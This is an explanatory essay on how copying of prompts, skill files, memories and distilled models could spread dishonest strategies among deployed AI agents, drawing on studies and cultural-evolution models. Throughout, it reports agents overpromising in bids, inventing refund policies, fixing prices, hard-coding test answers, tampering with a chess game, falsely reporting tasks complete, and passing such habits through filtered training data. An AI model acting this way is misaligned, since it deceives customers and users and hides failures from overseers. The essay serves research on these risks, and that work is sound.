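# How imitation between deployed AI agents could spread dishonest strategies

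## Copying, dishonesty and the conditions for spread

A deployed agent is an AI system that acts over many steps for a user or a firm, outside its developer's training runs. It may answer customers, write and test code, or negotiate a price. Most consist of a language model with text and software around it. The agent's operator, the person or firm that runs it, can change that text and software or swap the model, so two agents with the same model can behave quite differently. An agent's strategy is whatever determines how it behaves in a given kind of situation. It can be contained in a prompt, a skill file, a stored memory or the model's trained weights.

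All of these are data, so they are very easy to copy. A skill file, for example, holds know-how for one sort of task, usually as a short description followed by plain-language instructions, sometimes with scripts attached. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of public skills at 1.43 million, nine times the figure three months earlier. More than half share a name with another skill. Users of one coding agent report that skills are shared as pasted snapshots, which don't record the original's source or version. Agents also draw on shared records of past work, such as code repositories or skill libraries, that several agents read and add to. In the coding teams that Vaid (2026) studied in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, the record was a file of teammates' latest submissions, each labelled accepted or rejected.

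Much of this copying is useful because it spreads good ways of doing a job. But some agents score well by deceiving someone, and an operator looking for a better prompt may not know which agents do this. Copying could then make deception more common, though it could also make it rarer if deceivers do worse once their customers find out, and other operators notice.

### A market of bidding agents

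A hundred firms might sell similar services, each using one sales agent to bid for contracts. Some agents describe accurately what their firm can deliver. Others overstate it, for example by promising delivery in six weeks when the firm needs ten. The client cannot check the bids before picking one. Occasionally, an operator whose agent is losing obtains the prompt or skill file of a rival that wins more, and installs it. If the rival overpromised, its late delivery and any resulting refund or lost business come months later, and the operator who copied the prompt may never hear about them.

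*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar market, in which two agents compete for a client's job in each of 50 scenarios. Each agent has a private profile of its true abilities, costs and timelines. The client, also a language model, receives only the bidders' statements, while a separate auditing model has access to everything and counts the false claims. Without instructions for or against deception, every model tested made at least one false claim in 84% or more of its single-round bids, and none won more than one contract in ten. Each agent then reviewed one session and rewrote its own instructions. The Qwen agent's win rate rose from 8% to 44%, and the share of its turns containing a deceptive claim rose from 52% to 68%.

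That result supports little beyond the assumption that overstating can win where nobody checks. The client never discovers a broken promise, so agents don't lose business through a bad reputation. The experiment also doesn't clearly show how much business an agent loses by being honest. A Gemini agent steered towards truthfulness won every contract, but the auditor still counted more than five false claims per session, so it is a poor example of an honest bidder.

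### Imitation and what resembles it

Imitation happens when an agent, or its operator, adopts a strategy because another agent used it. The copier does not have to watch the other agent at work. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) defines social learning as learning influenced by observing another individual "or their products", and a prompt or a skill file is such a product.

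An agent can also learn a dishonest strategy from its own results, without copying anyone. The agents in Ying and colleagues' study mostly learned this way. They bid, reflected on the outcome and revised their own instructions, though each could also see its opponent's moves while reflecting. If agents across a whole market learned to overstate this way, closing every skill library would not stop it.

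Agents can also behave alike because they share a model. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) placed coding agents in teams with a peer whose conduct the experimenters controlled, and gave them a test that contradicted the task. Of 180 agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, 155 had written the expected answer into their code by their first test run, before the peer said anything. An observer who saw only the finished work might have mistaken this for copying. To show imitation, an experimenter has to compare agents that saw a peer cheat with similar agents that did not.

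Some malicious instructions make agents copy them. An attacker might plant text in an email that tells any agent reading it to paste the same text into its outgoing mail. The text then spreads like a computer worm, whether or not the agents carrying it win contracts. Malicious content can also spread through ordinary reuse. Jia and colleagues found copies of a known malicious skill, clawhub1, in another project's repository, and the habit of pasting skills between repositories is enough to explain how they got there.

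Copying also differs from conspiracy, in which agents agree on a plan, such as rigging a tender, and rely on each other to keep to it. An imitator needs no agreement, and the agent it copies may never find out. In the bidding market their interests conflict, because every new copy of a winning pitch reduces the advantage of the agent that used it first. Agents can also influence each other without discussion. In the teams where the controlled peer cheated, 332 of 420 agents read its message, but agents in only 9 of the 140 teams posted anything.

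### What makes a strategy dishonest

A dishonest strategy gains by causing false beliefs. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) turn a similar idea into a three-part test in their survey *AI Deception*. A signal is deceptive if it leaves the receiver with a belief that differs from the sender's, the receiver acts sensibly on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the sender. The plainest case is lying to a counterpart, as in the inflated bid, which clearly meets all three conditions. The client believes the work will take six weeks and awards the contract on that basis, and the firm gets the money.

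Reward hacking is less clearly dishonest. An agent hacks a reward when it passes an automated check without doing the task the check was meant to measure. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code to produce whatever the faulty test expected, which the instructions forbade. An agent can cheat this way without telling anyone anything false. Chen and colleagues accordingly distinguish reward hacking, which exploits a loophole, from deception, which works on beliefs, though they allow that one can lead to the other.

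The argument for counting the cheat as dishonest is that the agent then hands over the code as finished and the user believes the job is done. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose judging a task twice, once from the full log of what the agent did and once from its final report. If the report indicates success and the log shows failure, the agent has deceived its user. They also disabled the tools that agents needed to read a file, then asked questions about its contents. Across 11 models, the rate of failing to admit the problem ranged from 27.5% to 97.5%. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark, likewise treats invented tool results and concealed failures as deception.

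Disclosure therefore affects whether an act counts as dishonest. Guo and colleagues classed a fabricated file as honest if the agent made clear that it was fabricated. In the peer experiment, one agent told its user about its workaround and defended it by saying that other agents had reported doing the same. That agent may have broken a rule, but it did not present the workaround as ordinary work.

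A falsehood can also be an honest error, as when a sales agent promises delivery in six weeks because it misread a schedule. Chen and colleagues suggest three signs that a falsehood has become strategic: it occurs more often when it benefits the sender, it recurs in similar situations, and it changes what the receiver does. Copying can turn an honest error into a strategic falsehood. Suppose a badly worded prompt causes the misreading, the agent wins contracts because of it, and other operators adopt the prompt because of that success. The falsehood then persists in the market because it wins contracts, even though nobody decided to lie.

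An agent can copy a dishonest strategy without intending to deceive. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) compares this to a person who reads out a misleading script on instruction. The listener may be deceived, but the deceptive strategy came from the script. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) distinguishes conditioned deception from tactical deception. A dog that whines at the door because whining gets it into the garden is an example of the first, and a poker player who bluffs because of what the opponent will believe is an example of the second. The paper proposes watching what the dog does when its owner is plainly sceptical. The same test would work on a sales agent that falsely promises a client a six-week schedule. The agent could be told that the client has already seen the firm's real schedule,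 and if it still promises six weeks, it is probably following a habit.

How much an agent's intention matters depends on why one is asking. Smith and colleagues care about it because a system that is trying to deceive may also try to defeat the tests for deception, whereas ordinary measurement of behaviour can catch a deceptive habit. Ying and colleagues report that Gemini agents explicitly chose deception in 80% of their turns, which looks tactical. Shkolnikov's argument is a reason for caution even there, since the experimenters had supplied the goal of winning the bid. Intention matters less to the spread of a strategy, because the client waits ten weeks and rival operators see the same win rate whether or not the agent meant to deceive.

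### Variation, transmission and selection

Culture here means information that individuals acquire from one another and that can affect what they do. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, take from the biologist Richard Lewontin three conditions under which culture evolves: behaviour must differ across the population (variation), it must pass from one member to another (transmission), and some behaviours must be more likely to spread than others (selection). They argue that agents built on language models meet all three.

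Agents in a fleet differ because they run different models and because operators prompt them differently. In the bidding market, the difference that matters is whether their promises are accurate or inflated. If every firm ran the same model with the same vendor's prompt, firms would have little to copy from each other until someone edited the prompt.

Strategies pass from an older model to its successor, from one agent to another through text that the second reads, and from operator to operator through files. The copies need not be exact, since cultural transmission tolerates larger changes than genetic inheritance does, and any member of the population can be the source. A copier may also have a rewriting bias, which is a tendency to change a strategy in the same direction each time it passes the strategy on. For example, a cautious model that rewrites a rival's pitch might change "we will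 deliver in six weeks" to "we aim to deliver in six weeks". A rewriting bias can make strategies either more or less honest.

Selection comes from the people who choose agents. Vallinder and Hughes describe users who replace an agent after seeing it do worse than its peers, and providers who give a weak performer a new prompt or model. They treat these replacements as generations, but acknowledge that real replacements would not happen all at once. Uptake is uneven among public skills. *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026) started from 133,149 skills on one marketplace, of which fewer than half reached ten downloads a week. However, downloads measure popularity, and a popular skill may not earn its users anything. Private prompts and memories leave no comparable public trail, so there is little evidence that Vallinder and Hughes's argument holds for them.

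The three conditions favour neither honesty nor dishonesty. Which strategies spread depends on how copiers choose what to copy. Payoff-biased imitation means copying others with a probability that rises with how much better they appear to do. An operator who sees contracts won but never sees refunds will judge by the contracts. Conformist imitation means copying the majority behaviour with a probability higher than its share of the group. *What is the extent of a frequency-dependent social learning strategy space?* gives the example of a group in which 75% of people braid their hair, where a conformist braids hers with a probability above 75%. Molleman, Pen and Weissing (2013), in *Effects of Conformism on the Cultural Evolution of Social Behaviour*, point out that following the majority can be a sensible fallback for newcomers who cannot tell what others earn. Drift is a change in how common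 a strategy is, caused by chance in who copies whom. Overstatement could take over a small market by drift even if it won no more contracts than accuracy.

Agents that copy often are not necessarily copying what works. In a search game reported in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), standard language-model agents copied others' positions 77% of the time, compared with 54% for humans. But the agents' copying correlated only weakly with their earnings (0.25), compared with 0.87 to 0.90 for two search algorithms in the same game.

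### From population genetics to machine culture

Darwin remarked in 1871 on a "curious parallel" between the ways languages and species change. Mathematical models of cultural evolution came a century later, as *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution* (Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues, 2024) recounts. The Stanford geneticists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman wanted to answer public claims that genes determine intelligence, and in 1973 they published two models in which children acquire traits by learning as well as by inheritance. Their 1981 book, *Cultural Transmission and Evolution*, developed a general theory with counterparts of mutation, selection and random drift. As *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* explains, they distinguished natural selection, which works through births and deaths, from cultural selection, which works through biases in what people learn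 from each other. Through cultural selection, an inflated sales pitch can spread among firms even if no honest firm goes out of business.

The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the human ecologist Peter Richerson added more psychology. They introduced biased transmission, in which learners prefer to copy some people or behaviours over others, and guided variation, in which people improve a behaviour through their own experience before others learn it from them. Their book *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985) brought this work to a wide readership. In their model of conformity, each person samples three others and is disproportionately likely to adopt the majority's behaviour. This makes people within a group more alike, though separate groups can settle on different customs.

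In 2023, Brinkmann and colleagues extended the theory to machines with the term "machine culture", meaning culture that machines mediate or generate. Their best-known example is the Go program AlphaGo, which beat expectations of human play with its 37th move in a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol. The program estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play that move. Professional play improved sharply afterwards, partly because people adopted the program's moves and partly because they invented others. People were the learners in that case, but in 2024 Vallinder and Hughes had language-model agents learn from each other, in a donation game where newcomers read the strategies of the previous generation's richest players.

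## Where dishonest tactics come from and how they are copied

Some agents develop dishonest tactics without instruction, and others get them from their operators. A tactic can then spread in a file, in an entry in a shared record, or in a newly trained model.

### Agents that deceive without instruction

Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, had 20 agents compete in a game of resources and war, all running gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from August 2025. For up to 40 turns, each agent built industry and weapons and could attack one of about five neighbours. Everybody lost if the players used up a shared biosphere. Each turn, an agent could announce whom it would attack next, or that it would attack nobody. The experimenters compared about 18,700 of these announcements with what the agents then did, and found that 44% were false when the prompt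 did not mention lying and 65% were false when a line in the prompt allowed it.

In most of the false announcements, an agent either threatened an attack and then held back (a bluff) or named one target and struck another (a diversion). Permitting agents to lie raised diversions from 17% to 34% of announcements. Agents promised peace and then attacked in only 0.4% to 2% of cases.

The 44% probably overstates how often the agents meant to mislead. An agent sees its neighbours' latest holdings before it acts, so it may threaten a weak neighbour and call off the attack when that neighbour arms itself. The study counts this as a bluff. But changes of plan don't explain why permission to lie raised the rate by 21 percentage points, which suggests that much of the increase was deliberate. The agents were also playing a war game, where human players would expect some bluffing, and the prompt behind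 the 44% didn't mention lying.

A second study, described in Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*, is closer to ordinary commerce. Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School, working with the AI safety company Andon Labs, gave 20 commercial models a simulated vending-machine business to run for a year. Each agent started with $500 and a few snacks, and had to find suppliers, set prices and handle complaints. Some worked alone, while others shared a market with three rivals they could email. The researchers asked the agents to maximise profit, and neither told them to cut corners nor forbade it.

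Agents denied refunds by claiming that defects were normal product variation. They invented company policies to avoid processing returns, and some fixed prices with competitors. Soltes regards this conduct as deliberate. But a tactic that cheats customers can also begin as a way to save effort. The simulation charged agents for the text they generated while reasoning, and their logs show that they went from weighing each refund request to dismissing most of them, often without review.

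The Harvard Gazette gives examples of misconduct but no rates, so the vending study can't be compared with the 44% from the war game. The study does show that agents from several developers will deceive customers when told only to make money. A later simulation of the same kind suggests that newer models still behave dishonestly. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Claude Opus 5 set a record average final balance of $11,182 while fabricating supplier bids. It is unclear how much of that money came from the fabrication.

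False reports also occur outside simulations. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) describes a two-week study in which twenty researchers tried to break agents that had real email accounts, file systems and chat channels. In several cases, an agent reported a task as complete when the state of the system contradicted it. One agent, asked to delete an email containing a secret, had no tool for deleting email. It reset its email account instead, without properly checking whether the secret was gone. That may have been an honest mistake. Because the researchers were trying to make the agents fail, these cases don't show how often this happens in normal use.

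Operators supply tactics too, sometimes without spelling them out. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* summarises 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, who were significantly more likely to cheat when they could delegate the act to an AI agent. The effect was especially strong when they only had to set a general goal, such as "maximise profit", rather than give an explicitly dishonest instruction.

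### Copying prompts and skill files

The simplest way to copy a strategy is to obtain a rival's prompt and paste it in. The copy is exact, and the operator can read all of it. If the prompt tells the agent to quote six weeks regardless of the schedule, a careful reader will notice. But an operator may miss a less obvious line in a long prompt, and even one line can change an agent's behavior considerably. In Bhandary and colleagues' game, adding only a passage that said lying was allowed raised the share of false announcements from 44% to 65%.

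Often no line in an agent's prompt calls for the dishonest tactic. Nothing in the vending agents' instructions told them to invent return policies. An operator who copied those instructions would see a harmless request to maximise profit and could still end up with an agent that cheats customers, because the tactic comes from the goal together with the model. The same prompt can therefore produce different behaviour on another model. A rival's agent may win by overpromising, but its prompt may produce ordinary bids when used with a different model.

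Operators who get skills from a marketplace usually pick them by description and popularity, and may never open the scripts that come with them. An operator who finds a problem in one pasted copy cannot easily trace the others.

An agent's behavior also depends on more than its skills. OpenClaw, the open-source framework that Shapira and colleagues used, stores an agent's personality, operating instructions, tool conventions and user profile in several files and loads them all on every turn. Someone who copies a successful sales skill without the accompanying instructions might leave out the one that kept the agent honest, such as an instruction to check the delivery schedule before quoting a date.

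An automatic prompt optimiser is software that writes variants of a prompt, tests each on sample tasks, and keeps the ones that score best. Its copies are inexact because it rewords the prompt each round, and it selects only by score. If a phrase such as "always express full confidence in the timeline" raises the win rate, the optimiser keeps it, even if nobody asks why it works. The Qwen bidding agents in Ying and colleagues' experiment did something similar when they revised their own instructions after a session and became both more successful and more deceptive. An operator who installs an optimised prompt gets no record of how the optimiser arrived at it.

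Prompts can teach a model only so much. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tried to improve a model's letter counting with instructions. The best instruction raised accuracy from 27.3% to 29.8%, while a model trained on another model's answers reached 59.8%. Cheating that needs an unusual skill may therefore be hard to pass on as text. Overpromising needs no special skill beyond the ability to write a bid.

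### Copying from memories and shared records

When agents share a record, they can copy tactics from it themselves. An OpenClaw agent keeps daily logs and a curated long-term memory, and it can edit all of its files, including its own operating instructions. A tactic that worked once can therefore become a standing instruction without an operator writing it. Shapira and colleagues also report unsafe practices passing from one agent to another, but they describe individual cases and don't measure how often this happens.

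A record usually contains the results of earlier work, perhaps with a label, like the "accepted" and "rejected" marks on submissions in Vaid's coding teams. The log showing how an agent got the result is often missing, so a reader can't make the comparison between log and report that Guo and colleagues propose. If only the report goes into the record, the next agent can't tell a faked success from a real one.

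Some tactics are copied more exactly than others. An agent can reuse code word for word, including a shortcut that returns the expected test answer. A memory entry is more often a summary that keeps the conclusion but omits the circumstances. Suppose a vending agent invents a rule that opened snacks are not refundable and writes it in a memory file that several agents use. The next agent finds what looks like company policy and quotes it to customers, who lose their refunds, yet that agent's reasoning would show no sign of intent to deceive.

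### Training on a successful agent's outputs

The third route, called distillation, changes the model itself. A firm collects the outputs of a capable agent, the teacher, and fine-tunes a smaller or cheaper model, the student, to produce similar ones. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a chosen set of examples. Distillation is a common way to get good performance at lower cost.

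The firm can read the training examples, but it cannot read the resulting weights in the same way, and the student only roughly resembles its teacher. If the examples include inflated bids, the student will probably learn to inflate bids by ordinary imitation. Good habits can be passed on the same way. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher to prefer reversible actions, such as archiving a file instead of deleting it. When a task called for deletion, its students still took the reversible option 82.7% of the time, compared with 1.0% for the original model.

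Two findings from 2025 make this route harder to judge by reading the examples. A student model can pick up a trait that appears nowhere in its training data, and training a model on one kind of bad behaviour can change how it behaves elsewhere.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues described the first effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenter tells a teacher model that it loves cats, then asks it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards any reply that contains anything besides numbers and separators. The experimenter then fine-tunes a student model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats. When asked questions such as "What is your favourite animal?", the student names cats far more often than it did before fine-tuning.

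The effect depends heavily on the two models being related. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a test in which a Qwen model prompted to love cats wrote a million number lists. After training, a student built on the same Qwen model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. A student built on Llama, a different model family, named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 before training.

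A trait such as loving cats corresponds roughly to a direction in a model's internal activity. Researchers can make the trait appear by pushing activity along that direction, which they call steering. The push also slightly changes which numbers the model writes. In one explanation of how the trait transfers, a student can learn to match those numbers by acquiring the same push, which also gives it the love of cats. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this explanation by finding that traits which steer a model weakly also transfer weakly. The directions differ between models, which would explain why unrelated students learn less.

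Dubiński and colleagues tested whether cheating can pass between models the same way as a harmless fondness for cats. They used a chess environment in which a model faces an engine it can beat only by tampering with the game, for example by overwriting the positions of the pieces. They steered a Qwen teacher until it tried to cheat in every game, had it write 100,000 number lists, and trained three students on them. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games on average, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students trained on numbers from teachers without the cheating habit tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games, so training on numbers did not itself cause the increase.

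The students in that experiment learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens (the small pieces of text that a model writes one at a time), whereas an operator imitating a rival usually sees only the text. Training on text alone can also work, but it may take much more data. In another test, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for 90,000 number lists answered 23.5% of such prompts in French. A student trained only on the text needed millions of lists and ended at 8.5%.

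Dang and colleagues ran an experiment that was closer to how firms copy agents. They trained a Llama teacher on 150 tasks for which deleting something was the right response. The teacher then wrote plans for harmless jobs, such as listing a directory, and the researchers threw out every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "remove" or "purge". They trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining plans and gave it 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file. The copy chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% before training.

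Some of that gap came from the teacher's very short plans rather than its bias toward deletion. A student that learned to commit to one action immediately sometimes picked a destructive one. To measure this effect, Dang and colleagues trained a control student from a teacher with the same terse style but no bias toward deletion, and that student scored 6.9%. They also ran a version in which agents could investigate a problem before acting and their actions took effect. In that version, 33.9% of the biased student's episodes ended with something irreversibly destroyed, compared with 11.2% for the terse control and 6.4% for the original model.

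This is good evidence that a habit can survive a filter meant to remove it, at least in small models. It is weaker evidence about dishonesty, because deleting a file does not deceive anyone. The results also varied widely between training runs, from 8.8% to 59.8% for the same pair of models in the first test. An operator who repeated the procedure once might see almost no effect or a very large one.

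Dishonest tactics are often conditional. For example, a sales agent might exaggerate only when the client can't check. The evidence is mixed on whether students learn such conditions from their teachers. The French-speaking students learned theirs in part, and never answered in French when the name was male or missing. Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to delete only after a trigger phrase, and its students didn't pick up the habit at all, though the teacher itself had not learned it very strongly.

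### How robust the hidden transfer is

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of one training method, LoRA, which keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small correction that is added to them. The correction's rank limits how complicated it can be. In their tests, subliminal learning was weak at very low ranks, strongest at intermediate ones, and weak again at high ones. It disappeared when they trained all the weights directly.

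How often a student showed the teacher's trait also depended on the surrounding prompt. In one setting, a student trained under Qwen's standard system prompt mentioned wolves, the teacher's favourite animal, in 50.4% of answers given under the same prompt. With no system prompt, the figure was 12.9%, close to the original model's 8.9%. An agent trained under one prompt and deployed under another might lose a hidden trait without its operator knowing the trait had been there.

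The objection about LoRA matters less here than for the theory of why the effect occurs, because LoRA is cheap and many operators who fine-tune an agent will use it. The chess and deletion experiments also used LoRA, so their results may not hold for firms that retrain a whole model. As for context, a change of task does not always remove the effect, since the chess students learned from lists of numbers and then cheated in a long game.

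Researchers also disagree about how closely related the two models must be. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different base models, the versions that existed before the experimenters' own training. Dubiński and colleagues found none when they tried to pass letter counting from Qwen to a Nemotron model. But in Dang and colleagues' first test, Qwen students of a Llama teacher chose destructive actions in 25.5% of trials, compared with 16.2% for the original Qwen, although one of the three students fell well below that baseline. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that transfer between raw language models, before any chat training, does not require the models to share starting weights, data or architecture. The safest reading is that a close relationship makes hidden transfer much stronger but isn't strictly necessary. Firms that distil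 a large model into a smaller one of the same family are therefore the most exposed.

A student may also pick up traits other than the one its teacher is known for. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that training can shift related traits together, so testing a student only for the teacher's known fault could miss a related one.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplies code with security holes and doesn't warn the user. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, about a fifth of its answers were misaligned, for instance praising AI rule over humans, while the original model gave no misaligned answers. The broad change did not appear in a comparison model trained on examples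 in which the user asked for the same insecure code for a security class. It therefore seems to have depended on the hidden harm to the user and not just on the insecure code.

According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), later teams got similar results by training Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. Such training can also make a model less honest. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning a large Llama model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. By the same mechanism, a firm that trains an agent on the transcripts of a cheating coding agent could make it less truthful with customers.

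It is uncertain whether imitating an agent that sometimes cheats would cause broader misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. Schreiber and Goldstein, cited in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), tried to replicate it and found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, mostly at the largest sizes. The measurements are also unreliable. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that rates shift substantially when a different judge scores identical answers, and that the usual tests don't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. Most of these experiments also used concentrated bad examples. A successful agent's transcripts would be mostly sound work with some cheating mixed in, so they may have less effect.

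The two effects can also combine. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) starts with a teacher model misaligned by narrow training and has it answer ordinary prompts. Even after a filter removes any answer that looks misaligned, student models trained on the remaining answers become somewhat misaligned, and more so when they learn from the teacher's full probabilities. A firm could therefore pass on the side effects of another firm's bad training data without seeing that data.

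### What happens when the copier rewrites

Language models often paraphrase what they copy. Random changes would mainly add variety, but if models tend to change the text in the same direction, small changes add up over many copies.

A made-up example shows how. Suppose operators copy sales prompts from one another at random, paying no attention to who wins, and a model rewrites each prompt on the way. In 1% of copies an honest prompt comes out dishonest, perhaps because "about ten weeks" became "under ten weeks". In 4% of copies a dishonest prompt comes out honest. If p is the dishonest share now, the share after one round of copying is

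p′ = p × (1 − 0.04) + (1 − p) × 0.01.

The share of dishonest prompts stops changing at 0.01/(0.01 + 0.04), or 20%, because as many prompts then turn dishonest as turn honest. With 1,000 prompts, 8 of the 200 dishonest ones turn honest each round, and 8 of the 800 honest ones turn dishonest.

The share of dishonest prompts eventually settles at 20% wherever it starts. In a market that begins with none, it reaches about 8% after ten rounds and 18% after fifty, and in one that begins with only dishonest prompts, it falls towards 20%. With more careful copying, at rates of 0.1% and 0.4%, the share still settles at 20% but takes ten times as long. If operators paste the text exactly, both rates are zero and the bias has no effect.

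Iterated-learning theory gives a reason to expect the end point of repeated copying to reflect the copier. The theory is about chains in which each learner learns from the previous learner's output, as in the game of telephone. In 2007 the cognitive scientists Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish analysed chains of learners who follow Bayes' rule. Each learner starts with a prior, which is the probability it assigns to each possible strategy before seeing any evidence. The learner then reads a text, uses the prior and the text to work out how likely it is that each strategy produced the text, and picks a strategy at random according to those probabilities.

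Write h for the previous author's strategy, d for the text and h′ for the copier's strategy. If strategies in the population already occur in proportion to the prior P, then after one more round of copying the share using h′ is

Σ_h P(h) Σ_d P(d|h) P(h′|d) = Σ_d P(d) P(h′|d) = P(h′),

so nothing changes. As long as texts leave some doubt about the strategy behind them, a chain that starts anywhere else moves towards the prior. After enough copies, the strategies in circulation reflect the learners' own expectations and retain nothing of the first author's. The invented market fits this pattern if the rewriting model expects four honest prompts for every dishonest one. If learners always adopt the likeliest strategy instead, a slight leaning can grow into a strong one.

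Language models are not exact Bayesian learners, and real copiers use different models with different leanings. The theory is still useful for deciding what to measure, which is how often a given model turns an honest prompt into a dishonest one and how often it does the reverse. A model's behavior in other settings is a poor guide to these rates. For example, a model that bluffs in a war game may well tone down a boastful sales pitch when asked to tidy up the wording. The instruction matters too, since "make this more persuasive" would probably make the text less truthful than "make this shorter" would.

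Fine-tuned models also keep some of their original behaviour. In the chess experiment, the teacher tried to cheat in every game, the original model in 10.9% and the students in 58.3%. The students therefore picked up a little over half of the difference between the teacher and the original model. Dubiński and colleagues tested only one generation. If each later generation picked up the same fraction of the difference between its teacher and the original model, the rate would fall back towards the original model's, to about 36% in the second generation and 24% in the third.

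## When copying higher earners spreads dishonesty

The copiers in the rewriting example picked prompts at random, but operators more often copy a rival because it earns more. Whether this spreads dishonesty depends on how much agents earn by lying and how that changes as more of them lie. The simplest case is a large market where copies are exact and everyone can see each agent's average earnings after penalties. Later sections cover late or hidden penalties and small markets, where luck also matters.

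### The pairwise comparison rule

Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, describe a rule for this kind of copying under the name pairwise comparison. An agent, or its operator, picks another agent at random and compares payoffs, meaning what each earns per round. It then adopts the other's strategy with probability

1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)),

where Δ is the peer's payoff minus its own and β is the selection strength. With β = 1, an agent copies a peer that earns 1 more in 73% of comparisons, and a peer that earns 1 less in 27%. At β = 0 earnings make no difference and every comparison is a coin toss. At very high β the agent always copies a better earner and never a worse one. The chance of copying a worse earner allows for mistakes and for operators who switch for reasons unrelated to money.

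*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) already applies the rule to language models. It treats each of five models as a strategy and has agents copy one another with β = 1, so an agent that copies another switches to that agent's model.

To get from single decisions to a whole market, let x be the share of agents that are dishonest, and from here on let Δ be the dishonest payoff minus the honest one. In each round every agent makes one comparison on average. An honest agent compares itself with a dishonest one in a fraction x(1 − x) of all comparisons, and the reverse happens equally often. Dishonesty therefore gains x(1 − x)/(1 + exp(−βΔ)) per round from honest agents that switch, and loses x(1 − x)/(1 + exp(βΔ)) from dishonest agents that switch back. The difference is

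dx/dt = x(1 − x) · tanh(βΔ/2).

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises from −1 to 1 and has the same sign as its input, so the dishonest share grows when lying earns more than honesty and shrinks when it earns less. The factor x(1 − x) measures how often honest and dishonest agents meet. It is zero when every agent is honest, so copying alone cannot introduce lying. Some agent must first invent the tactic or get it from its operator.

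For small payoff differences, tanh(βΔ/2) is close to βΔ/2, and the equation becomes

dx/dt ≈ (β/2) · x(1 − x) · Δ.

Apart from the constant β/2, this is the replicator equation, the standard model of evolution in large populations. In this model, a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. Biologists use it to model the spread of animals that leave more offspring, and economists use it to model firms that copy each other. Under the tanh version, the market moves in the same direction and settles at the same point, and only the speed differs. With β = 1 and a payoff difference of 1.5, the replicator equation overstates the speed by 18%.

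### A bidding market with numbers

In the bidding market, suppose that an honest agent earns 1 per round and a dishonest agent earns

1 + g(1 − x) − qL.

The payoff difference is Δ = g(1 − x) − qL, where g is what a false promise gains when every rival is honest, q is the chance that the client detects it, and L is the penalty. The gain shrinks as x rises because a six-week promise wins business only while other bidders promise ten weeks. It is reasonable to assume that false promises can gain something, since the Qwen agent of Ying and colleagues won more contracts as it became more deceptive.

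With g = 2, q = 0.1, L = 5 and β = 1, a single liar among honest agents earns 2.5, which is 1.5 more than the others. While lying is rare, the number of liars doubles about every 1.1 rounds. If 1% of agents lie at the start, about half do after nine rounds and 70% after sixteen. Growth then slows, because each new liar reduces the gain from lying. When 75% of agents lie, the gain is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, which equals the expected penalty, so the two strategies earn the same. If the share went any higher, honest agents would earn more and lying would fall back to 75%.

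In general, the share of lying settles at 1 − qL/g, or at zero if qL is at least as large as g. The next table shows how the outcome changes with the chance of detection.

| Chance of detection (q) | Extra earnings of a lone liar | Rounds for lying to double while rare | Share at which lying settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 75% |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 25% |
| 0.4 | 0 | no growth | 0% |

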